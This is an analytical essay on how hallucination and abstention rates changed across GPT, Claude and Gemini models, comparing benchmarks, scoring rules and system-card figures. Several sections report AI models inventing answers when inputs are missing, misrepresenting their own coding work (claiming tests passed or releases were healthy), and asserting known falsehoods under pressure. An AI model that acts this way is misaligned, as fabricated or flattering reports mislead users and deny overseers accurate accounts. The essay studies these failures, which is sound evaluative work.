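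A change in the number of claims per answer is a likely explanation. In August, GPT-5 made about 7.5 claims per answer, of which about 0.34 were false. At December's rate of 1.1%, 7.5 claims would include only 0.08 false ones. But 7.3% of the December answers contained a major error, so almost every false claim would have to be a major error, and each would have to be in a different answer. It's more likely that the December answers contained many more claims, either because GPT-5 wrote more or because the grader divided its answers more finely. If they contained 30 claims each, a rate of 1.1% would mean 0.33 false claims per answer, about as many as in August. Harder prompts, or a stricter standard for what counts as major, could then explain the rise in answers with major errors.

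In the December card, OpenAI compared all three models on one test, and the error rate fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 by 27% measured by claims and by 21% measured by answers. Figures from the two cards can't be combined into one trend, because the results contradict each other. Between the launch of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the error rate would seem to have fallen by 82% measured by claims, from 4.5% to 0.8%, but risen by 21% measured by answers, from 4.8% to 5.8%.

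OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, can't extend the series because its baseline safety evaluations don't include a hallucination test, as those in the GPT-5.2 card did. OpenAI did check for deceptive answers by having GPT-5.4 write a new final reply in real conversations with GPT-5.2 and labelling the results automatically, but it uses this check mainly to catch large regressions. A more informative result comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, where GPT-5.4 asked for further context much less than GPT-5.2 did and so had to assume any facts it needed but didn't ask for. OpenAI lists the drop in requests for context as a weakness where information may be missing.

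### Less abstention after GPT-5.1

OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-5.2 guessed more. For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI repeated the August tests of whether a model admits that it can't do a task, and reported how often each model answered deceptively.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts resembling past cases of deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
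| Missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken search tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In ordinary traffic, GPT-5.2 was the more honest model by a wide margin, but it was much more likely to invent an answer when an image was missing. OpenAI attributes this partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of saying that it had no image. Strict rules can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient. When a coding task didn't match the code supplied, GPT-5.2 tended to try writing the whole codebase from scratch, which OpenAI considers a good-faith effort.

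AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's closed-book test of factual questions, shows a similar turn. The company's own pages confirm some of the figures. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, with a net score of 20, which means it got 37% of all questions wrong. In September, they listed GPT-6 Astra with the highest net score, 44. Most of the other figures below come from a third party's copy of Artificial Analysis's records and are unconfirmed. The wrong-answer shares are calculated from the other figures.

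| Model | AA hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | about 38% | 32% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | – | 35–50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | about 60% | 37% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | about 63% | 19% | 18% |

The range for GPT-5.2 assumes that its accuracy was between those of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, the third-party copy has a hallucination rate of 89%, while the April figures work out to 86%. Rounding could just about explain the difference, and so could a different effort setting or a later grader.

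GPT-5.1 appears to have had about as much knowledge as GPT-5, but it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions because it declined to answer more often. This is the improvement developers claim when they say a model has learned to admit ignorance. By GPT-5.6 Sol, the models had a good deal more knowledge, but the improvement was gone. Of every hundred questions, Sol failed to get 40 right, and it answered 37 of those wrongly instead of declining.

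The test's instruction to give just the answer may have contributed to the guessing, because GPT-5.2 was known to favor answering in the requested format over admitting that it had no answer. But a model that followed the rest of the instructions closely would not have guessed so freely.

GPT-5.5 guessed more than GPT-5.1 but was at least as good a model for most purposes. It gave about 19 more right answers per hundred questions and five more wrong ones. GPT-5.1 would be the better choice only where a wrong answer does at least roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be the case in medicine or law.

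### How both sets of figures can be right

A model's wrong-answer share depends on both its accuracy, k, and its AA hallucination rate, g:

Wrong-answer share = (1 − k) × g

On everyday prompts with search on, k is close to 1, so a small gain in k can outweigh a large rise in g. On hard closed-book questions it often can't. An invented example, with one older and one newer model:

| | Older model | Newer model |
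|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers when it lacks the right one (g) | 50% | 90% |
| Everyday questions with search: right | 97% | 98.5% |
| Everyday questions with search: wrong | 1.5% | 1.35% |
| Hard questions without search: right | 38% | 57% |
| Hard questions without search: wrong | 31% | 39% |

GPT-5.2 guesses nearly twice as readily as the older model, but OpenAI can truthfully report that it makes fewer errors in everyday use. That is probably the main reason OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 improved while its abstention got worse.

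Counting claims instead of answers widens the gap. Say a model writes 30 claims about a medicine, of which 29 are common knowledge and one is an invented dose. Its incorrect-claim rate is 3.3%, although the dose may be the only thing the user needed. An AA-Omniscience question would cover only the dose, so the whole answer would count as wrong. A model can also lower its incorrect-claim rate by leaving out a detail it is unsure of, which is good behaviour but doesn't count as abstention. The share of answers with a major error is a better guide for users. For GPT-5.2 that share was 5.8%, while its incorrect-claim rate was 0.8%.

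OpenAI's figures are more relevant to people who ask ChatGPT ordinary questions with search on, while AA-Omniscience is more relevant to developers who call the model without search and to anyone whose questions are so obscure that a search may find nothing.

### HalluHard: hard questions with search on

OpenAI's test combines easy questions with search, and AA-Omniscience combines hard ones with no search, so neither can show how much search helps on hard questions. *HalluHard* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, a separate model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions for each, making a three-turn conversation. An early mistake can carry over into later answers. An automatic judge with web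 search follows the citations in the answers and reads the sources in full, including PDFs.

GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it, a reduction of less than a third. The best configuration tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, had a rate of about 30%.

In the GPT-5.2 card, by contrast, OpenAI reports hallucination rates below 1% with browsing in five subject areas, including legal and regulatory questions and academic essays. Both results are for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, in partly overlapping fields, so a lack of search can't explain the gap. The questions differ in difficulty, since OpenAI sampled ChatGPT traffic while *HalluHard* was designed to be hard. The follow-up questions also matter, because *HalluHard* found that the error rate varied with a question's position in the conversation. *HalluHard*'s judging may also be stricter, since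 a judge that checks claims against the cited source could mark down a true claim if the citation doesn't support it. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

An unconfirmed *HalluHard* result for GPT-6 Astra is 27.2%, eleven points below GPT-5.2. But the question set changed between the two results, so an unknown part of the difference comes from that change.

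### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

On AA-Omniscience, Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the third-party figures hold, it gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and three more right ones. Most of its lead therefore comes from declining the kind of question that Sol got wrong.

The reversal doesn't depend on the third-party figures. In the September list from Jackson and colleagues, the third most accurate entry has an accuracy of 65%, and Astra is not among the top three, so its accuracy was at most 65%. Its net score was 44, so it got at most about 21% of questions wrong, and its AA hallucination rate was at most about 60%. GPT-5.5 got 37% wrong in April. The switch to an OpenAI grader between the two dates is unlikely to explain a 16-point fall, since Claude Fable 5's score rose by only about three points around that time.

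OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports an improvement, on a new test. The test used de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and measured whether a model's new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings.

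This choice of conversations favours a newer model. Suppose two models are equally good and each makes an error in 10% of conversations, partly from gaps in its knowledge and partly by chance. If testers keep only the conversations in which the older model failed, it will fail again wherever a knowledge gap caused the error. The newer model has different gaps, so it will do better. The bias is largest if Sol or closely related models produced many of the flagged answers. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the set probably contains few confident falsehoods that are hard to spot.

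OpenAI's numbers for the improvement changed several times within about a day. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the launch post. The post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By early evening the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they had returned to the original values. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first version and about a fifth in the second. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, setup and run. That is plausible, but a variation of a few points would be as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate.

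Reuel and Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that the card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of items. With 500 conversations, the sampling error on a rate of 4.2% would be about 1.8 percentage points either way, and with 5,000 it would be about 0.6. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 12.2% unless the test was very small. Without the number of items, readers cannot tell whether Astra's true rate on these conversations is nearer 2% or 4%.

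The 4.2% is also not comparable with GPT-5.2's 5.8% for answers with a major error, because OpenAI had changed the conversations and no longer counted only major errors. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the safety scores in the Astra card, saying they are generally not comparable with those in older cards because graders, datasets and policies change.

OpenAI does not explain why hallucinations dropped. The card's section on hallucinations only reports the result, and none of the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concerns factual accuracy. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment for the model as a whole.

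OpenAI's work on honesty is the closest thing to a lead. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment at every stage, from choosing training text to grading answers during reinforcement learning. One test gave the models a task that would normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Training a model to admit that a tool is missing might also teach it to admit that it doesn't know a fact. But GPT-5 had learned to admit that an image was missing and still guessed heavily on questions of fact, which is a reason to doubt this explanation.

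OpenAI has said less about whether the change lasted. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with better slides, spreadsheets and documents and with lower costs. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That is little evidence about guessing, because GPT-5.2 also did far better than GPT-5.1 at professional work but guessed more. It is still unclear whether GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 decline to answer as readily as GPT-6 Astra. Comparing them on AA-Omniscience would require scores for all of them on the same version of the benchmark.

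## Anthropic from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers. Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet comes next, and Opus was the largest until 2026, when the company added a tier above it. Each model in the new tier comes in two versions with different safeguards, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted users.

In November 2025 Claude models had the three lowest AA hallucination rates in Jackson and colleagues' first round of tests: 28% for Haiku 4.5 and 48% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic had lost most of this lead by September 2026, when the rate for Fable 5.1 was 73%, not far below the 81% listed for GPT-5. But Fable 5.1 also knows far more than the 2025 models did, so its higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it gives more wrong answers.

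### Anthropic's factual tests

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to answer when it is confident of the right answer and to decline when it isn't. It describes a broad set of tests of this in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June. Four sets of closed-book questions measure factual recall:

- 100Q-Hard, an internal set of hard questions written by people
- SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA
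- AA-Omniscience
- ECLeKTic, a Google set covering twelve languages

Each reply counts as right, wrong or declined, and Anthropic reports the net score alongside the breakdown. It ran these tests on Mythos 5, so the results don't include answers from the older model that handles some of Fable 5's questions.

Mythos 5 had a much higher net score than Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 on all four sets. It also beat Mythos Preview, the first model in the new tier, on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience, and roughly tied with it on the other two. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 improved by getting more questions right, whereas Opus 4.8 had improved mainly by abstaining when unsure.

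Opus 4.8 still gave the fewest wrong answers on three of the four sets. Mythos 5 gave about as many wrong answers as Mythos Preview. So a user who mainly wanted to avoid false answers would have been better off with Opus 4.8, even though it answered fewer questions correctly and ranked well below Mythos 5 on net score.

Anthropic used a narrower factual test, the published part of AA-Omniscience, for its next two big releases. It is the only factual test in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

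| Model | Net score on the published questions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | about 44 | – |
| Mythos 5 (June) | slightly above 57 | – |
| Opus 5 (July) | 49 | 11 more right and 6 more wrong per hundred than Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 57 | more right and more wrong than Mythos 5 |

The score for Opus 4.8 can be calculated from the Opus 5 figures, assuming that Anthropic's "11%" and "6%" are percentage points. On that assumption, Opus 5 answered 17 more questions per hundred than Opus 4.8, giving 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. This is an improvement unless a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Anthropic writes in the card's summary that Opus 5 hallucinates factual claims slightly more than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall.

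Mythos 5.1 went a little further in the same direction. Anthropic reports that it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and has a slightly lower net score, though the difference in score is within the margin of error.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and adds that testers found the models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. Clearer answers are easier to check, but they aren't necessarily more accurate or better hedged. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on the model's poor calibration when judging whether ideas in biology work are new. This is a different skill from recalling facts, so the result is only a hint about how the model handles factual questions.

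### Why Anthropic's scores are higher than Artificial Analysis's

Anthropic's net score for Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience is 57. Artificial Analysis's September figures for Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, work out to 43 on the same benchmark. The 14-point gap is larger than most of the differences between successive Claude models.

The fallback to an older model, Opus 4.8, explains little of the difference. If the fallback affected 9% of questions for Fable 5.1, as it did for Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 scored 13 points lower on them, it would lower Fable 5.1's score by about one point.

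The choice of questions probably matters more. The published questions have been available since November 2025, and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Mythos 5.1, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. The published questions may also be easier than the private ones. Differences in grading, instructions or reasoning effort could contribute too. Whatever the cause, Anthropic's scores shouldn't be placed in the same series as Artificial Analysis's. They are more useful for comparing Claude models with one another, though newer models have had more opportunity to learn the published answers.

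### Whether the larger models guess more

The figures for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the first version of AA-Omniscience come from Artificial Analysis and its researchers. The other hallucination rates in the table are unconfirmed, because they come from a third party's copy of the company's records or from search excerpts. The 70% rate for Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 is consistent, though, with the model's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 on that version's leaderboard, which imply a rate of about 69%.

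| Model | AA hallucination rate | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 28% | at most 39% | at most 28% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | at most 39% | at least 29% |
| Opus 4.1 | 48% | at most 39% | at least 29% |
| Opus 4.5 | 61% | at most 57% | at least 26% |
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | – | at most 42% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | roughly 50% | roughly 20% |
| Fable 5 | 64% | 65% | 22% |
| Fable 5.1 | 73% | 67% | 24% |
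| Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 70% | 68% | 22% |
| Opus 5.5 (v1.1) | 50% | – | at most 50% |

The limits come from other models' results. GPT-5 was the second most accurate model in the first round, at about 39%, so none of the three Claude models in that round can have scored higher. GPT-5.5 led in April 2026 with 57%, so Opus 4.5 cannot have scored higher than that. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is rougher. It starts with Anthropic's net score of 44, subtracts the 14-point gap between Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.1 and Artificial Analysis's lower score for Fable 5.1, and combines the result with the 39% hallucination rate.

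Since the AA hallucination rate can rise just because a model has learned more, the wrong-answer share is a better sign of new guessing. If Opus 4.1's accuracy was at its upper limit of 39%, it got 29 of every hundred questions wrong and declined about 32. Fable 5 got 26 more right and 7 fewer wrong, and declined 19 fewer. Opus 4.1 would have produced the same result if it had learned the answers to 19 questions it used to decline and 7 it used to get wrong, and treated the rest as before. Its hallucination rate would have risen from 48% to 64% without any new guessing. If Opus 4.1's accuracy was below 39%, its wrong-answer share was higher and Fable 5's improvement was larger.

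The newer models do seem to guess more than Opus 4.8, though. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8, and so did Mythos 5 on three of the four question sets. More knowledge can't explain that increase. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Fable 5 but also about as many additional wrong ones, as one would expect from a model that had begun to answer questions it had an even chance of getting right.

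So Opus 4.8 looks more like the exception than Fable 5 does. Anthropic had given it an unusually strong tendency to abstain, and didn't keep all of it in the models that followed. Opus 5.5 may have regained some of that tendency. If its 50% rate is right, it gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 as long as its accuracy is above 56%.

Model size seems to have mattered in 2025. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, got at most 28% of questions wrong, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 each got at least 29% wrong. The real gap must be larger, because Haiku 4.5 would have reached 28% only if it had answered no questions correctly. It presumably gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained so often.

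A copy of the leaderboard from March 2026 lists a hallucination rate of 0% for Opus 4.1, which had 48% at launch. The zero is almost certainly a missing value, because a true 0% would mean that the model never gave a wrong answer to thousands of questions chosen for their difficulty. The figures for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 rose after Artificial Analysis regraded the answers, so their launch figures shouldn't be compared with regraded figures for other models.

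### False premises and missing inputs

In the June card, Anthropic also tested whether Claude notices when a question has no good answer, such as one based on a false premise. Anthropic asked about each false premise directly ("Does X exist?") and then in a question that assumed it ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passed only if it rejected the premise both times. Opus 4.8 did best, Mythos 5 came second, and Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did worse.

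A second version uses science and mathematics problems in which the user proposes a wrong answer, sometimes with pressure to accept it. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same, ahead of all the Opus models. But the score is how often the model reaches the correct answer, so a model that is better at mathematics will do well even if it is no better at resisting the user.

Two further sets of 500 prompts lack something the model needs. In one, the user asks Claude to run code, read a file or query a database, but Claude has no tool for it. In the other, the prompt mentions an attachment that isn't there, an earlier conversation that never happened or a template with an unfilled slot. Anthropic reports the share of prompts on which each model avoided making something up.

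| Model | Missing tool | Missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

With 500 prompts, the differences between Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on missing tools could be due to chance. On missing references, Mythos 5 invented something in 18% of cases, three times as often as Mythos Preview, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

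Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps on knowledge questions and hurts when necessary context is missing. That fits the comparison with Opus 4.8, which gave fewer wrong answers on most of the factual sets. It fits the comparison with Mythos Preview less well, because the two Mythos models had similar shares of wrong answers on factual questions, but one was much better at noticing a missing attachment. Noticing a missing input seems at least partly separate from knowing when to decline a factual question, as it was for GPT-5.

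Anthropic left both sets out of the honesty sections for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so neither has a direct follow-up. The nearest substitute is its automated audit, in which another model runs thousands of simulated conversations and scores Claude's behaviour. One score covers invented or misrepresented files, tool outputs and user messages. On it, Opus 5 did slightly worse than earlier models, within the expected noise, and Mythos 5.1 did significantly better. That suggests the problem with missing inputs became less serious, though the audit covers a much wider range of failures than the June test did.

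Anthropic uses the name "overconfidence" for a much narrower test, in which Claude is asked for the exact command to run a program it has not seen in training. In one version, Claude has no tools and should say that it doesn't know, which Mythos 5 did every time. In a second version, Claude has tools, and the user quotes a subtly wrong command from a colleague. Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct itself afterwards. Opus 5 later came close to a perfect score on this version, but Anthropic reported in its system card that the model also gave more wrong answers to factual questions, so the improvement in checking commands evidently didn't extend to recalling facts.

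### Confident answers from an unsure model

Anthropic has some evidence from inside its models about whether there was any sign that a wrong answer might be wrong, which the answer alone doesn't show. The company was surprised by how often Opus 5 worded an answer as certain despite internal signs of uncertainty.

Anthropic uses a tool called a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's internal activity at each word into a short description. In one test, a user asked Mythos 5 about an image that had been replaced with a placeholder. The model described the image in detail anyway, and the tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned fabrication. Anthropic also reports that when Opus 5 invented facts, its internal activity represented them as invented, and lists this among the main themes in a large set of transcripts.

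This evidence has several weaknesses. Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up. The Opus 5 transcripts came largely from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't show how common the pattern is in ordinary use. But if the pattern is real, the model sometimes guesses confidently despite having information that could have led it to abstain. In that case, better training might reduce such guesses without teaching the model new facts. OpenAI found something similar in the written reasoning of o1.

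The main honesty regression that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 was on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say the opposite. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on it than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to, it would write that the moon landing was faked, after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but seemed harmless. The model was not overconfident in this case, because it had correctly judged the claim to be false.

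### How Claude summarises its own coding work

Developers increasingly give Claude long programming tasks and read only its final summary, so an overconfident summary can hide a failure completely. For the June card, Anthropic took transcripts of coding work from earlier training runs with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, unbuilt features or design decisions that nobody had approved. It placed each transcript in Claude's context as if the work were Claude's own, and asked for a status report or a description of the code change. Some requests were neutral and some began by praising the work. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures.

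Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about the card, gives a dishonesty rate of 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. These numbers are unconfirmed but consistent with Anthropic's description, which says that earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, and that Mythos 5 was slightly less honest than Opus 4.8 but far more honest than every other Claude model tested.

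Anthropic deliberately chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user in its own summary, so the 65.2% does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.6 misleads its users. This selection makes the test harder for every model, and probably hardest for those that resemble the original ones. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the improvement, as OpenAI's test on conversations with flagged errors may have done for GPT-6 Astra. Still, selection alone is unlikely to make a small improvement look fourteenfold.

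A low rate on this test doesn't rule out the same failure in longer work. Anthropic says the test transcripts are shorter than those with similar failures in real use, although it expects the models to rank in the same order there. The shortcomings it lists from its own use of Mythos 5 include one case in which the model claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not, and another in which it reported a software release as healthy without sufficient checks.

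Opus 4.8 improved in both the honesty of its summaries and its factual abstention. Of the Claude models in the June card, it had the most honest summaries and gave the fewest wrong answers on most of the factual sets. If the unconfirmed hallucination rates are right, it abstained only slightly more readily than Opus 4.7, with a hallucination rate of 39% against 42%, but its coding summaries were far more honest. By the same measure, Fable 5 abstained much less readily than either, with a rate of 64%, though its summaries were nearly as honest as those of Opus 4.8.

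The later releases show the same separation, but only in the automated audit, because Anthropic did not include the coding-summary test in the honesty sections for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 was considerably better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work, though its disclosures were sometimes so dramatic that Anthropic called them distracting. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Each model still gave more wrong answers to factual questions than the model Anthropic compared it with. Training improved honesty about the models' own work faster than honesty about what they know, possibly because a failed test appears in the transcript for the model to report, while a gap in its knowledge leaves no such record.

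## Google from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4

Google's Gemini models changed more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro had an AA hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% at its release at the end of September 2026. Argon also got slightly fewer questions right, although it scores far higher than earlier Gemini models on Artificial Analysis's overall index. It guesses less, but it may also decline questions it could have answered.

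### What Google has claimed

Until Argon, Google mostly supported its claims about factuality with results from tests it had built. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haas and colleagues reported an F-score of 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified. In December 2025, Google published results on FACTS, a set of factuality tests from its laboratory Google DeepMind. Mashable reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest, but called them the top of a failing class.

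Neither test measured how often a Gemini model invents something in ordinary use. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, in May 2026. In *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, Werth criticised the company for not disclosing how often the model hallucinates, lies or flatters its users. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such figures. A Google spokesperson told Mashable that more safety results would come with the rest of the 3.5 series, which Google expected to release in June. But Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* suggests that the company chose to work on Gemini 4 instead. In the meantime, it released three more Flash models, 3.6 to 3.8, between July and September, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

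Google made a much bolder claim for Argon. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reports that hallucination rates fell by more than two thirds and that Argon is less inclined to push ahead with tasks it can't do. The summary doesn't name the hallucination test or the older model used for comparison. Mowshowitz complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on some measures and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

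The choice of older model for comparison probably matters little for hallucination. In unconfirmed figures, 3.1 Pro and the recent Flash models have AA hallucination rates between 50% and 65%. Argon's 15% would be at least 70% lower than any of these, which is consistent with Google's claim.

### How FACTS and SimpleQA Verified treat guessing

FACTS Parametric is the closed-book part of FACTS. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's researchers began with questions that had interested many users and kept those that were difficult for models. Every answer had to appear in Wikipedia and be either a fact that doesn't change or one tied to a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

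Models train on Wikipedia, so their training data probably includes the answer to every question in FACTS Parametric, and a wrong answer is most likely a failure of recall. AA-Omniscience uses more specialised sources and so probably contains more questions whose answers the model never learned, which makes it the better test of whether a model declines when it should. FACTS Grounding, another part of the FACTS benchmark, tests whether an answer keeps to a document supplied with the question. Like Vectara's test, it provides little evidence about guessing from memory.

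Ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued. Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees, but considers guessing less of a problem in programming, where an attempt that may not work can still be useful. Mashable reports Google's FACTS results as accuracy. First place in a ranking based only on accuracy is not evidence that a model guesses less.

The F-score on SimpleQA Verified does penalise some guesses. With c right and w wrong answers to N questions,

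F-score = 2c / (N + c + w)

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score and, if the answer has a chance q of being right, adds 2q to the numerator on average. The attempt therefore raises the F-score on average whenever q is greater than half the current F-score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an F-score of 55.6, the break-even chance was about 28%, compared with 50% under the net score. A model could therefore improve its place on SimpleQA Verified by giving answers that were more likely to be wrong than right.

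### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash

AA-Omniscience has the longest series of outside results for Gemini. The hallucination rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the later Flash models are unconfirmed, and so is Argon's accuracy on version 1.1. The wrong-answer shares are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | AA hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
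|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 88% | at most 39% | at least 53% | at least 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 50% | 55% | about 23% | about 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash | 55–65% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 51% | 7% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (v1.1) | 4% | about 48% | 2% | about 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 11% | 58–59% | about 5% | about 37% |

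Gemini 2.5 Pro came third for accuracy in the first round of tests, behind GPT-5, so it answered at most about 39% of questions correctly. Aigazine's *GOOGL Gemini 3 Pro shows 88% hallucination rate vs Grok 4's 64%* reports the same 88% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and interprets this as a sign that the newer model inherited the older models' faults. But Gemini 3 Pro gave at least twelve fewer wrong answers per hundred questions because it knew the answer much more often, though it was just as likely to guess when it didn't. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* attributes part of the model's general improvement to changes in its architecture.

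The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 40 models at launch, with a net score of 13 and accuracy 14 points above that of the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gave its accuracy as 54%. A later copy of the results from Artificial Analysis lists 56%, but with a hallucination rate of 88%, that accuracy would give a net score of about 17 rather than 13. The 54% therefore belongs with the launch results, and the 56% probably comes from a later run or a different grader.

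Gemini 3 Flash followed in December. Its 91% hallucination rate led to headlines such as TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart, but when it doesn't know, it makes stuff up anyway*. According to VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast, and weirdly dishonest*, Artificial Analysis found it the most accurate model it had tested. The later copy puts its accuracy two points below Gemini 3 Pro's, so their ranking isn't reliable. Both models answered roughly four questions in ten wrongly.

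The first large drop in guessing came with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. If its hallucination rate was about 50%, it gave 16 to 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3 Pro, with nearly the same accuracy. New knowledge can't explain the drop. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older card for the architecture and training data. The most likely cause is a change in the later stages of training, when a model can learn to decline to answer without learning new facts.

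The later Flash models seem to have improved too. If their accuracy stayed near Gemini 3 Flash's 54%, rates of 55% to 65% would mean 25 to 30 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 42 for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Three fewer right answers and 34 fewer wrong ones

Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon had 51% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate at launch. This was the lowest hallucination rate among models with at least 45 points on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Per hundred questions, Argon gave three fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro and 34 fewer wrong ones. It declined or gave a partly right answer on 42 questions, compared with 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, 87% of Argon's were right, compared with 57% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

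Gemini 3 Pro would be the better choice only for someone to whom a wrong answer did less than a tenth as much harm as a right answer did good. Even so, the two models rank differently under different scoring rules:

| Rule, applied to the same results | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54 | 51 |
| F-score | 55 | 64 |
| Net score | 13 | 44 |
| Points towards the Intelligence Index, out of 15 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

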